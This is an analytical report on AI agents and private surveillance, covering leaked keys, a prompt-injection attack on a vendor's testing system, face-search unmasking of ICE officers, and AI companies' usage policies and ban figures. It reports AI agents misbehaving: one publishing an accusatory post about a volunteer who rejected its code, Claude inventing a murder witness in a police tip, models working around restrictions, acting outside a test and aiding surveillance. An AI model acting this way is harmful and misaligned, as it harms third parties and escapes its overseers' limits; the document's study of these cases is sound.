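A small firm that sets up an agent usually means no harm, but it gives the agent passwords, customer files and an access key for the AI service, and may have nobody responsible for tracking where those end up. Anthropic found that the stolen access on sale to criminals comes most often from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed their keys in apps, websites, chatbots or public code. A thief can sell a key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to be the owner's. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

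An agent can also leak secrets, because it cannot always tell the material it should work on from instructions it should follow. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to make an AI vendor's automated testing system reveal its keys to several AI services. The same attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. A dental practice with an off-the-shelf agent is unlikely to be better protected than that vendor.

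Careless use of an agent can also harm the people it looks into. Suppose a lettings agency with three employees asks an agent to check 12 applicants for a flat. The agent searches the web, links a pseudonymous forum account to one of them, reads there about a long depression and marks the applicant as a risk. The employee sees only the agent's ranking of the applicants. About one in ten of the names that Lermen and colleagues' agent gave for Hacker News users was wrong, so the depression may be someone else's. Under European data protection law, the agency would be responsible for handling health data it did not know it had, and if the applicant demanded a copy, it might reply in good faith that it held none.

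Larger organizations make such mistakes too, but they have more chances to catch them. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the site had a written policy on AI tools, and its editor-in-chief checked recent work for other cases and found none. The policy did not prevent the error, but it gave the editors a standard to apply afterwards. In a two-person newsroom, the only person who can review the article may be the one who made the mistake.

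### Harm that nobody asked for

The withdrawn article was partly about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An account run by an AI agent had proposed a minor improvement to the code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports on his own site that the post accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh told readers that the agent had looked up his personal information online to write it.

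Shambaugh worked under his own name, so nobody had to identify him. The agent used what he had done in public to build an accusation against him, and published it without an editor's review. The Decoder reports that about a quarter of commenters believed the agent.

It is less clear whether anybody asked for the post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run agents on their own machines and gives each agent a file describing its character. The standard file describes the agent as "becoming someone" and allows it to rewrite the description as it learns. Shambaugh's explanation is that an agent with the role of a scientific programmer treated the rejection as an attack on that role. This is plausible, but either the operator or the agent could have changed the file, and the operator could also have told the agent to hit back. An outsider cannot tell from the blog post which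 of these happened, which helps anyone who wants to harass someone and blame the software.

An incident during testing at Anthropic is better documented because the company had logs. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, about a real killing. The model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and submitting a tip is an obvious example for a page with a tip form.

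Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The website gave no description of a perpetrator. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to send forms. The list was an attempt to write down common sense, but it did not cover what Claude did. A person given the same list would have understood that inventing a witness to a murder was out of the question.

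Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the tip in one of four groups of unintended actions, alongside cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server or accessed data that required a fee. The company describes the real-world impact of all of them as minimal. That is true of the tip, but only because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring.

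Fortune also reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This explanation fits the tip badly, because nothing blocked the model. It did roughly what the task called for, but on a page where it should have done nothing. Training a model to give up when it meets an obstacle would not obviously help here, because the model failed to recognize that strangers would receive the form.

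Testers outside the company have seen more serious behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, and the cybersecurity safeguards that protect generally released models were off, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. But an ordinary user's agent also has internet access, and usually no institute reads its logs. Harm from a privately run agent may never come to light unless a victim notices it, as Shambaugh did.

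### What agents refuse to do

An AI agent, like a private detective, can refuse a job. Refusal matters more here than in most uses of AI because it comes before the harm, while almost all legal checks on private surveillance apply only afterward.

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in conversation may be less reliable when it acts as an agent. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports on tests that the company ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in early 2026. Both models were more susceptible to misuse when they operated a computer through its screen, and in some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards serious crimes, including some involving chemical weapons. The tests covered crime in general and did not measure refusal rates for dossiers or harassment, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

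Anthropic also describes what Claude refused to do when real users asked for help with surveillance and political control. The users in the table worked for states or appeared to, but a private person could want much of the same help.

| Operation | What Claude refused | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas | Profiled people with money or family troubles, and drafted messages to them |
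| Chinese municipal security | At first, a report on people likely to cause unrest | Later, guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control" |
| Iranian security units | Openly stated profiling and propaganda | Wrote much of the surveillance software they wanted |
| Russian-run radio station in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants so that security forces would act against them | Wrote slanted news, and scored staff on their political loyalty |

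Claude refused the most plainly harmful requests more reliably than the ordinary-looking work around them. A program that matches phone numbers to names looks much the same whether a delivery firm or a secret police force asks for it. Another Iranian user produced working tools for spying on people even though Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests. A 90% refusal rate doesn't measure whether the user ended up with a dossier on the person being watched, and in several of these operations the user did.

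Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one of the Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. The table probably makes refusals look less effective than they are, because it lists cases the company found noteworthy, and a user who gave up after one refusal would not be among them. To measure refusals properly, researchers would have to give several agents the same realistic goals, some legitimate and some abusive, and record how often each agent produced a usable result. The test needs legitimate goals because an agent that refuses every request to look somebody up would also fail the nurse who wants to know whether the man she met online is a fraud.

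### Does an agent give one person the power of an institution?

Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its report supports the claim about labour. The French-speaking hacktivist and the consultant in Mali each did work that until recently would have taken a team, and in some of the criminal cases single operators dealt with dozens of victims at once.

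Cost is also largely no longer an obstacle. Lermen and colleagues spent only a few dollars to identify a forum user, and criminals with stolen API keys pay nothing.

There is less evidence that agents can replace specialist skill. A user without Arabic could run an operation in Arabic, but many of the hackers already knew something about hacking. One of the Hunan students had been an intern at a security company and was being interviewed for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist knew enough to design a scanning tool and direct a group of agents. These people became much more productive, but that does not show that an agent can turn a complete beginner into an expert, and the ex-partner with a grudge is usually a beginner. For that person, a face search or a €30 phone app, described in the previous two sections, may still be more useful than an agent.

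Institutions also have better access to data, an advantage that does not depend on labour. The platform in Mali is powerful because a state can access the networks of three phone companies. A private person with the same software would have no data to put into it. The Chinese municipal police could query a government surveillance database, and the Iranian units had national identity records. A private user can get such data only by buying it, as Ella's former partner bought her addresses, or by stealing it. This has become easier because every large leak makes more records available. The hacktivist's search engine relied heavily on data from other people's break-ins.

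Private users also still face legal risk, at least if someone can identify them. A private person who hacks a political party commits a crime, without the state permission that an official compiling a dossier on a dissident usually has. Delegating the work to an AI agent may make that person easier to catch, because a hosted service can keep a record of what the user asked for and when. Anthropic's investigators worked from such records. Investigators lose this advantage if the user runs an open-weight model at home, where no company is watching, or hides their identity by using someone else's API key.

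Institutions also have people they can send to a location. One Chinese security bureau used Claude to collect the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, but an officer or an informant would still have had to go there. Even the dating-app studio hired people for live video calls, so that suspicious customers would see a real face.

An AI agent gives one person something like an institution's administrative staff, but without the institution's authority or access to closed records. That can be enough to do serious harm. Private individuals who track others still lack the state's power to punish people, but if they publish the names and details of a movement's supporters, strangers who hate the movement may go after those people.

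Autonomy is also a poor measure of danger. Anthropic points out that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it found. Autonomy reduces the effort an attack takes, so people who were never worth an attacker's time become worth targeting. In private surveillance, these people include minor critics, former colleagues and volunteers who close someone's proposal.

### Agents on the side of victims and small defenders

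The same tools could help the people they threaten. An agent could search for Ella's new address every week, draft a removal request to each data broker that lists it and check whether the entry has gone. It could also write a subject access request for a wrongly accused shopper and track the one-month deadline for a reply. Institutions give this tedious work to staff, while individuals, especially frightened ones, tend to abandon it.

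Small organizations perhaps have the best case for using AI agents. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on a wholly new kind of technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, devices without the latest updates and services left open to the internet. A charity with no security staff could set an agent to look for those weaknesses in its own systems. The agent would only need to find a weakness, such as an exposed key, before an attacker did.

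An attacker's agents may still be quicker. In some of the criminal cases, a break-in took two or three hours, and one Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it. A charity that checks its systems once a month will be too slow to keep up, although it could now afford to check them continuously.

Defenders of individual privacy often depend on other people's cooperation, which limits them more than speed does. Ella's agent would have to get every broker to delete her address, while an abuser's agent needs to find it only once. Some companies may not reply at all, as PimEyes did not answer even the Hamburg regulator. Agents can make it easy to send a thousand requests, but brokers can also use agents to refuse them.

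Restricting powerful agents to trusted users is one way to try to keep the defensive uses while preventing some harmful ones. *How AI companies' usage policies draw the line* covers such verified-access programmes. They suit a security company or a hospital, which can prove what it is, but a woman hiding from a former partner would have to reveal her identity to another company to get access.

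## Private watching as a check on power

A rule that stops a stalker from identifying a stranger can also stop a bystander from identifying a police officer who has beaten somebody. Some writers on surveillance therefore want ordinary people to have more of these tools. Their argument dates from the 1990s, before the public could search the web for a face.

### Brin's two cities

The American physicist and novelist David Brin, in *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), describes two future cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can call up any street camera and also watch what happens inside police headquarters. An officer arresting a teenage shoplifter there is careful about the suspect's rights because strangers may be watching. Brin would find it hard to get used to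 either city but thinks the second is plainly better. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says.
2. Laws against watching restrain ordinary people more than the rich, the police and a skilled elite, who will find ways round them.
3. Liberty depends on holding the powerful to account, and people cannot do that without seeing what the powerful do.
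4. So restrictions on watching leave the powerful able to watch and blind everyone else.
5. It is therefore safer to let everyone watch, provided that people can also see who is watching them.

The first premise is partly right. PimEyes still operates although the EU has banned building databases like its own. But the SpyFone order put a seller out of business, and a law that makes a tool rarer and more expensive restores some practical obscurity even if it cannot abolish the tool.

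Brin's argument depends on people being able to see who is watching them. He compares privacy to a restaurant, where diners seldom stare because others would catch them. Paper screens between the tables would help a peeper, who could poke a hole and look through unseen. A face search engine is more like the screen, since the person searched for never hears about it, and so is a disguised app on a partner's phone. By Brin's reasoning, PimEyes should tell people who has searched for them. The warnings that phones give about a stranger's AirTag come closer to what he had in mind.

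### Watching from below

In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) coined the title word from the French for "below" and "to watch" to mean people observing the organizations that observe them. In 2001 the team staged five performances with wearable recording devices in the streets, shops and restaurants of a large Canadian city, and staff often reacted when they saw a customer recording. Many big shops that filmed their customers did not want customers to take pictures, though the team had never seen a sign forbidding it.

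Mann and colleagues distrust regulation, which they call "as much pacifier as solution", because outside agencies end up controlling the information and the person under surveillance has little power over those agencies. Byron Long's case gives their view some support, because the footage that cleared him belonged to the shop that had accused him.

Their best-known example is George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. A state jury did not convict the officers, but a federal jury convicted two of them in 1993. Holliday recorded what happened in front of him and did not need to identify anyone. Most American federal appeals courts that have considered the question now recognize a right to film the police in public. The case for filming does not automatically extend to running an officer's face through a search engine.

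### Does seeing help people without power?

The security expert Bruce Schneier gave the standard reply to Brin in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). An officer who demands your identity card can search police databases for your name, open a record on you or put you on a list. Seeing the officer's card in return gives you nothing comparable. People with more power gain more from each new fact, so equal disclosure can widen an existing gap in power.

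Schneier wants cameras trained on the police because forcing openness on government narrows the gap in power between it and the public, while forcing openness on ordinary people widens that gap. In one example, Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that the questioning took place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury.

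Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* answers that citizens can pool their power through campaign groups and loosely organized crowds. Brin also suspects that elites themselves would decide which people count as a dangerous elite. This is a fair worry, but the law has long drawn such lines without leaving them entirely to officials. Freedom of information acts open government files but not private ones, and American libel law makes it harder for public officials than for private citizens to sue their critics.

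Crespo's recording needed somebody who could act on it, a forum in Bovens's terms, and the court was one. Schneier's reply is much stronger where no such forum exists.

### Investigators and survivors

Open-source investigators establish facts from material available to outsiders, such as videos, satellite images and social media posts. In 2018 a BBC team examined a video of soldiers shooting two women and two small children, which Cameroon's government had dismissed as fake. The team matched the hills in the background to a place in the north of the country, estimated the date partly from shadows, and named three of the soldiers. A military court later sentenced four men to ten years in prison.

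The investigative group Bellingcat got a different result in Russia. In December 2020, it and its partners named officers of the FSB security service who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Some of their evidence was phone and travel data bought on Russia's black market. Russia prosecuted none of the officers, although Britain and the United States later imposed sanctions on several of them. Strict rules against buying personal data would have blocked this investigation, but Ella's former partner found her new addresses in a similar way.

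Survivors of abuse can also use face search to check who is contacting them, for example when an unfamiliar account sends a friend request. This benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have counted how often survivors do this. A survivor who suspects a particular man only needs to compare the account's photo with one of him. If she has no idea who it is, she needs a service that can name anyone, and that service would also help her abuser find her.

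### Unmasking immigration officers

In 2025 many officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that carries out deportations, began wearing masks during arrests. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, responded with a website called ICE List. Ng, in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, reports that an AI tool generates a guess at what the covered face looks like, and volunteers run that image through face search engines such as PimEyes.

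Skinner estimated that this method had identified at least 20 masked officers, out of more than 100 ICE employees on the site. The Catalan newspaper Ara attributes about a hundred identifications to AI, but it seems to have confused the two figures. Skinner also estimated that about 60% of the matches were wrong. That means about 40% were correct, compared with 69% for the cameras in the Foodstuffs trial. The generated images are also partly invented. Volunteers check each match by other means before the site publishes a name, but Ng's report gives no error rate for that check.

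Leaks have exposed far more people than face matching has. Migrant Insider reports that the list had reached 2,000 names by January 2026, when a leak more than tripled it. In October hackers published records of more than 41,000 employees of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, in a searchable archive called Icepick. *DHS leak* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the hackers as saying, "They have our information, so it's only fair." Leaked names are accurate but aren't linked to anything the people did, while a face match links a name to a filmed act but often gets the name wrong.

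The site's opponents and defenders disagreed about what kind of information this was. *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online* (Starks, 2026) reports that ZeroFox, a DHS contractor, asked the hosting company FlokiNET to remove the data because it was stolen and could be used to locate real people, whoever they were. FlokiNET refused, arguing that work identities describe people "in the exercise of public authority". ZeroFox's rule would also protect a leaked staff list of a secret police force, while FlokiNET's treats 41,000 people as if all of them made arrests. Neither company decided the matter, because the registrar that managed the web address suspended it, and the site came back the same day under another registrar.

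### App stores and lawmakers

Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting where officers were, in October 2025. The Justice Department had complained about the app after a gunman attacked an ICE office in Dallas. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, notes that Apple had earlier removed HKmap Live, an app that Hong Kong protesters used to follow the police. In September 2026 Apple again said it had removed ICEBlock out of concern for officers' safety, according to Sellers (2026), in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents' safety*. The two people who died in Dallas were detainees, and an ICE office has a public address, so the attack is weak evidence that such apps put officers in danger. A live map could still help someone ambush a team in the street.

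That danger hardly applies to Eyes Up, an app that archives recordings of ICE activity. AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026) reports that a judge found official demands to remove the app had probably violated its creator's right to free speech. In November the government agreed to stop pressing Apple and Meta about it. The settlement binds the government, but under the state action doctrine Apple can still refuse the app.

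Congress has rival bills on identifying immigration officers. The VISIBLE Act would require officers to identify themselves clearly, though an aide to its co-sponsor, Senator Gary Peters, told Politico that the senator had serious concerns about outside groups using face recognition. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation, so it might not cover naming an officer after an arrest is over. In *Blackburn Sounds Alarm on Leftist Activists Doxxing ICE Agents* (2025), her office cites an 830% rise in assaults on ICE officers but gives no count and links none of the assaults to an online identification.

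Some states have passed or proposed laws against officers wearing masks, and the federal government is fighting them in court. *States Try to Unmask ICE Agents. Feds Are Fighting Back* (Park, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers cited a face recognition project as a danger to officers, although the project was a work of art that could not identify anybody.

### Telling scrutiny from stalking

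Four features might separate these uses from stalking: the target's public role, the public nature of what they did, the watcher's purpose and the audience for the result.

FlokiNET's test is whether someone has a public role, which is not enough to settle what people may find out about an off-duty police officer. If it were, anyone would be justified in following an officer to her children's school. But some off-duty behaviour matters to the public, as when an officer stopped for drunk driving shows a badge to avoid arrest. An officer's role gives people a reason to want her name, and what else they may reasonably find out depends on her conduct.

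Judging private watching by the target's role and conduct assumes that the watcher has the right person. Volunteers trying to identify a masked officer filmed performing official duties in public may name a man who had no part in what was filmed. Misidentification is more of a danger in private investigation than in stalking, because stalkers usually know their target, and the only safeguard is to check the identification.

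Anyone tracking a police officer can claim a legitimate purpose. An officer's violent ex-husband can say that he is exposing misconduct, and he may even believe it. The information he collects is better evidence of his purpose than what he says, because her home address and shift pattern would add nothing to a complaint about an arrest.

The choice of audience matters most when a crowd is investigating. In January 2026 an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. People online used AI to draw the officer's face without the mask and attached the wrong name to it, and a gun-shop owner in Missouri with that name received abuse. Reporters found the officer's real name through court records. The crowd published to everybody before anyone had checked, while the reporters had editors and could be sued for libel. Yet a rule that investigators may report only to the authorities would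 have failed in Cameroon, where the authorities were denying the crime.

A workable test would be whether the information helps people judge what someone did in an official role, and whether anyone verified that person's identity before publication. The filmed arrests on ICE List could pass the first part, but most of its entries for back-office staff would not.

### The asymmetry objection

Blackburn's office told Politico that the senator opposes the public's use of face recognition to identify ICE officers but supports its use by the police. Erie County's ban on private face recognition likewise exempts government bodies. Brin's followers can object that such rules let the government, the stronger watcher, keep tools that the public loses.

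The state is using these tools. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks immigration status from a face. NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) collected dozens of accounts of confrontations with officers, including from activists and journalists who said officers had photographed them, called them by name or led them to their own homes. Three people who had observed ICE operations sued in July 2026, claiming that DHS had recorded them and then revoked their membership of its programmes for faster border checks, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). If the claim is true, it illustrates Schneier's point, because an observer who learns an officer's name has no comparable power over the officer.

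Defenders of restrictions can reply that the state answers to courts, legislatures and auditors, while private watchers mostly do not. That is right in principle, but a lawsuit may take years, and masked officers are hard to sue because anyone claiming damages from an individual officer eventually needs a name.

They can also reply that most of the people private tools expose have no power. ICE List identified about 20 officers using a service that makes everybody else searchable too, including Ella. Even Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To 'Identify' ICE Officers*, which is critical of the masks, does not welcome the method. This is a good argument against an unrestricted right to name strangers, but it does not justify removing an archive of filmed arrests, which exposes hardly anyone except the officers.

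It would be better to give citizens the information by right than to leave them to search for it. If officers had to display a name or number and the law protected people who film them, a ban on searching for strangers' faces would reduce accountability only slightly. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology adds that officers would be safer if people could get their personal details removed from the internet. Such removals would also protect Ella, and they would not hide who made an arrest.

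This answer depends on the state's cooperation, and the American government is in court to keep its officers masked. For now, closing face search to the American public would remove one of the few ways, however unreliable, to identify masked officers. A legislature that wanted to close it could first put into effect a requirement that officers identify themselves.

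## How AI companies' usage policies draw the line

A lettings agency that uses an AI agent to check applicants for a flat has accepted the AI company's usage policy as part of its contract. The applicants are not party to that contract, so they depend on the AI company to notice a breach and act on it.

Usage policies apply to more than a company's direct customers. The *Business terms* of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, forbid firms that build on its models from letting their own users break OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, covers everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who use Claude through another firm's product. Users are also responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, they therefore cannot excuse a violation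 by blaming the agent.

Software monitors how customers use the models, and safeguards can block a reply. If the company decides that a user has broken the policy, it can restrict or close the account. Anthropic treats blocked replies and action against accounts separately, since a block does not by itself mean that the user did anything wrong.

### Act, purpose, consent and actor

A rule against watching people can ban an act, such as identifying passers-by from live video, no matter who does it or why. It can ban an act only when it is done for a certain purpose, such as unmasking someone in order to harass them. It can require the consent of the person watched. Or it can depend on who is acting, so that a police force may do what a private detective may not. The main clauses on watching people fit these four types as follows.

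| Line drawn by | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | No live biometric identification in public | No inferring race, religion or politics from biometric data | No such clause |
| Purpose | No inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons | No unmasking people or compiling dossiers in order to harm them | Possible exceptions for education, documentary, science, art or public benefit |
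| Consent | No face databases, and no monitoring or profiling with private information, without consent | No tracking without consent, and no tools for it | No tracking without consent, and no use of biometrics where the law requires consent and the user lacks it |
| Actor | Police, security and intelligence uses need approval | Some governments can negotiate their own terms | No such clause |

A rule against specific actions is the easiest to apply, because the request usually shows what the user wants done, but it also blocks people with good reasons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, forbid "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", with no exception for consent. The wording closely follows the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI's changelog records an update to reflect "applicable laws" four days before the act's first bans took effect in February 2025.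 But the act bans live identification only for law enforcement, and OpenAI dropped that limit. A shop in Texas that uses OpenAI's services therefore accepts a stricter rule than the act imposes on a shop in Paris.

A rule based on the user's purpose comes closest to capturing what makes watching someone wrong, but the company sees only what the user types, and a stalker can copy a victim's request word for word. A rule based on consent is also hard to apply, because the model cannot ask the person being watched, who is not in the conversation. A rule that depends on the type of user requires the company to find out who its customers are.

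The consent clauses also differ in what they protect. OpenAI's covers attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information". This wording may not cover facts anyone can look up, which practical obscurity used to protect. Anthropic's clause lists a person's location, movements, online activities, communications and associations, and also covers the analysis of data somebody collected earlier. Using an agent to read ten years of a neighbour's public posts to keep track of her would clearly break Anthropic's rule but might not break OpenAI's.

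Anthropic's policy also has a gap. It forbids combining personal data into profiles for sale without people's consent, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". A data broker that sells addresses to anyone can argue that it isn't furthering any prohibited use. Ella's former partner bought her address from such a broker.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter and has not changed since December 2024. It forbids generating or distributing content that "Tracks or monitors people without their consent". Since content cannot track anyone, the clause makes sense only if it means content that helps a person do so, such as a program or a summary of someone's movements. Google's rule on biometrics depends on "legally-required consent", so what it forbids varies by country.

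Contracts and the law can also set different requirements. Cornelißen advises firms whose products analyse individual employees' messages to make sure they have consent or another legal basis. Anthropic's clause mentions only consent. European regulators tend to distrust consent from employees, who may not feel free to refuse. An employer could follow European law by relying on another legal basis and still break its contract with Anthropic.

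### How Anthropic's tracking rule grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had two rules on tracking. One applied to everyone and required consent for tracking. It appeared in a list of deceptive practices that included fake reviews and pyramid schemes. The other applied only to businesses and barred "Covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals". This second rule also covered gathering information on people to "report on their identity", and gave face recognition and predictive policing as examples.

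In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) merged the general rule and the business rule into one rule for all users. The new rule kept the examples of face recognition and predictive policing but dropped the word "covertly", leaving consent as the only test. Under the old business rule, a shop with a sign on its door could have argued that its cameras were not covert. It would struggle to argue that everyone who walked past the sign had consented. The change was smaller than it looks, because the general rule already applied to businesses, but individuals now faced an explicit ban on running face recognition on their neighbours without consent.

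The merged 2024 text also dropped any mention of gathering information to report on someone's identity. The 2026 text covers unmasking again, for everyone, but only where the user means to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm the target. It also adds tracking a person's property, which would include a car, and building surveillance tools for others to use.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says they draw on misuse the company had seen in the past year, including in surveillance. The clause on tools matches a case from that period. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the company banned an account in June for using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform, so it was already enforcing something like the new rule. Still, a developer who read only the 2024 text could not have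 been sure that analysing old chat logs counted as tracking.

Anthropic also lowered its threshold for restricting accounts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, the September 2025 wording let the company restrict an account if it learned of a violation, while the new wording requires only that it suspect one. The lower threshold suits surveillance cases because the company can't see what a user does with a dossier. But the company could also more easily cut off a support worker whose questions about stalkers look like a stalker's.

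### Five hard cases

The entries below apply the companies' usage policies to five cases: a shop that scans every customer for people who have attacked its staff, a woman who wants to know who is sending her anonymous threats, a parent who monitors a child's phone, an abuser who monitors a partner's phone that the abuser paid for, and a reporter who tries to identify an official in a video. The entries are interpretations of the policies, since none of the companies has published a ruling on cases like these.

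| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with a watchlist of violent offenders | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy unless Google makes an exception |
| Victim unmasking an anonymous harasser | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Parent's monitoring app | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Abuser who owns the partner's phone | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy | Breaks the policy |
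| Reporter identifying an official | No clear answer | Probably allowed | No clear answer, but an exception is possible |

The shop's situation is like that of Bunnings, whose scanning an Australian tribunal found proportionate. The shop's scanning would still break OpenAI's ban on live identification, if "public spaces" include shops, and its ban on face databases without consent, since nobody on the watchlist has agreed to be there. It would also break Anthropic's tracking clause, which mentions face recognition. Google's biometrics clause might allow the scanning, because the tribunal found that Bunnings did not need consent, but Google's tracking clause has no such qualification. A company may set stricter rules for its own product than the law does. But the tribunal heard evidence about axes, threats and the available alternatives before it ruled, and a shopkeeper has no comparable way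 to present evidence to an AI company.

The woman asks a chatbot to compare the threatening posts with those of three men she knows, so that she can give the police a name. Anthropic's unmasking clause allows this unless a criminal charge counts as "harm to the target". But its tracking clause forbids monitoring a person's online activities without consent, even in old data, and has no exception for good purposes. The two clauses conflict, and the policy does not rank them. Under OpenAI's wording, the posts are public, but the name behind them is private information that the harasser has not authorized anyone to reveal. There is a real argument for strictness here, because the model may pick the wrong man and she may believe it.

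None of the three companies mentions parents. Taken literally, their consent rules would stop a mother from seeing where her 7-year-old is, which the companies surely did not intend. Anthropic exempts consumer apps "where a user has opted in" but does not specify whether that user is the parent who installs the app or the child who carries the phone, which is the main point of dispute when the child is 17.

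The policies are clearest about the abuser. All three depend on the consent of the person being watched, so it makes no difference that he paid for the phone. The computer security section of Anthropic's policy also prohibits tools that monitor devices "without authorization of the system owner". The abuser is the owner, so that clause doesn't cover him, and only the tracking clause prohibits what he is doing. A policy written only in terms of computer security would fail to protect the person he is watching. The policies are also hardest to enforce against him, because he is telling the truth when he asks for help setting up "my phone".

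Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance section, "provided these activities are not used for the purposes prohibited above". If those purposes include tracking people without consent, the exemption has no effect, so the condition presumably refers to harassment and harm. But an accurate story about an officer who beat someone will harm the officer, and is meant to have consequences. Anthropic also doesn't define journalism. A newspaper would surely qualify, but the volunteers who name masked immigration officers might not.

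OpenAI has no exemption for journalism, but its ban on live identification would not cover a recorded video, and the name of an official on duty may not count as "private or sensitive". Generating a guess at the face behind a mask is more likely to break the rules, because OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google lists documentary work and substantial public benefit among the grounds on which it "may make exceptions", so a reporter could argue for an exception but could not rely on getting one.

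### What the ban figures show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

Bans rose nearly eightfold, while the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. The company may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and someone running hundreds of fake accounts will just open more. But at 63,000 bans a day, human reviewers cannot be examining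 most of them closely.

Anthropic's ban figures don't show how many accounts were banned for surveillance, because the company does not split them by type of violation. The total can also include bans for unrelated reasons, such as opening an account from an unsupported country, which *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists among the grounds for a ban.

OpenAI publishes less, and its *Trust & transparency* gives no total of bans or appeals, though it counts government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Apart from the company's own interest in such numbers, the child abuse figures are exact because American law requires companies to report that material to an outside body. No outside body receives reports about unmasked forum users or tracked partners, so no company has had to count such cases.

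European law requires somewhat more. The EU's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish figures on its moderation of certain services and lets users challenge decisions, first within the company and then through an outside dispute body. But OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company counts warnings as suspensions, so the figures don't show how many people lost access. No EU government ordered OpenAI to act against illegal content in 2025.

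The companies publish selected cases as well as totals. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations. Such reports, like the cases of misused agents that Anthropic chose to publish, show how people misuse the tools but not how often.

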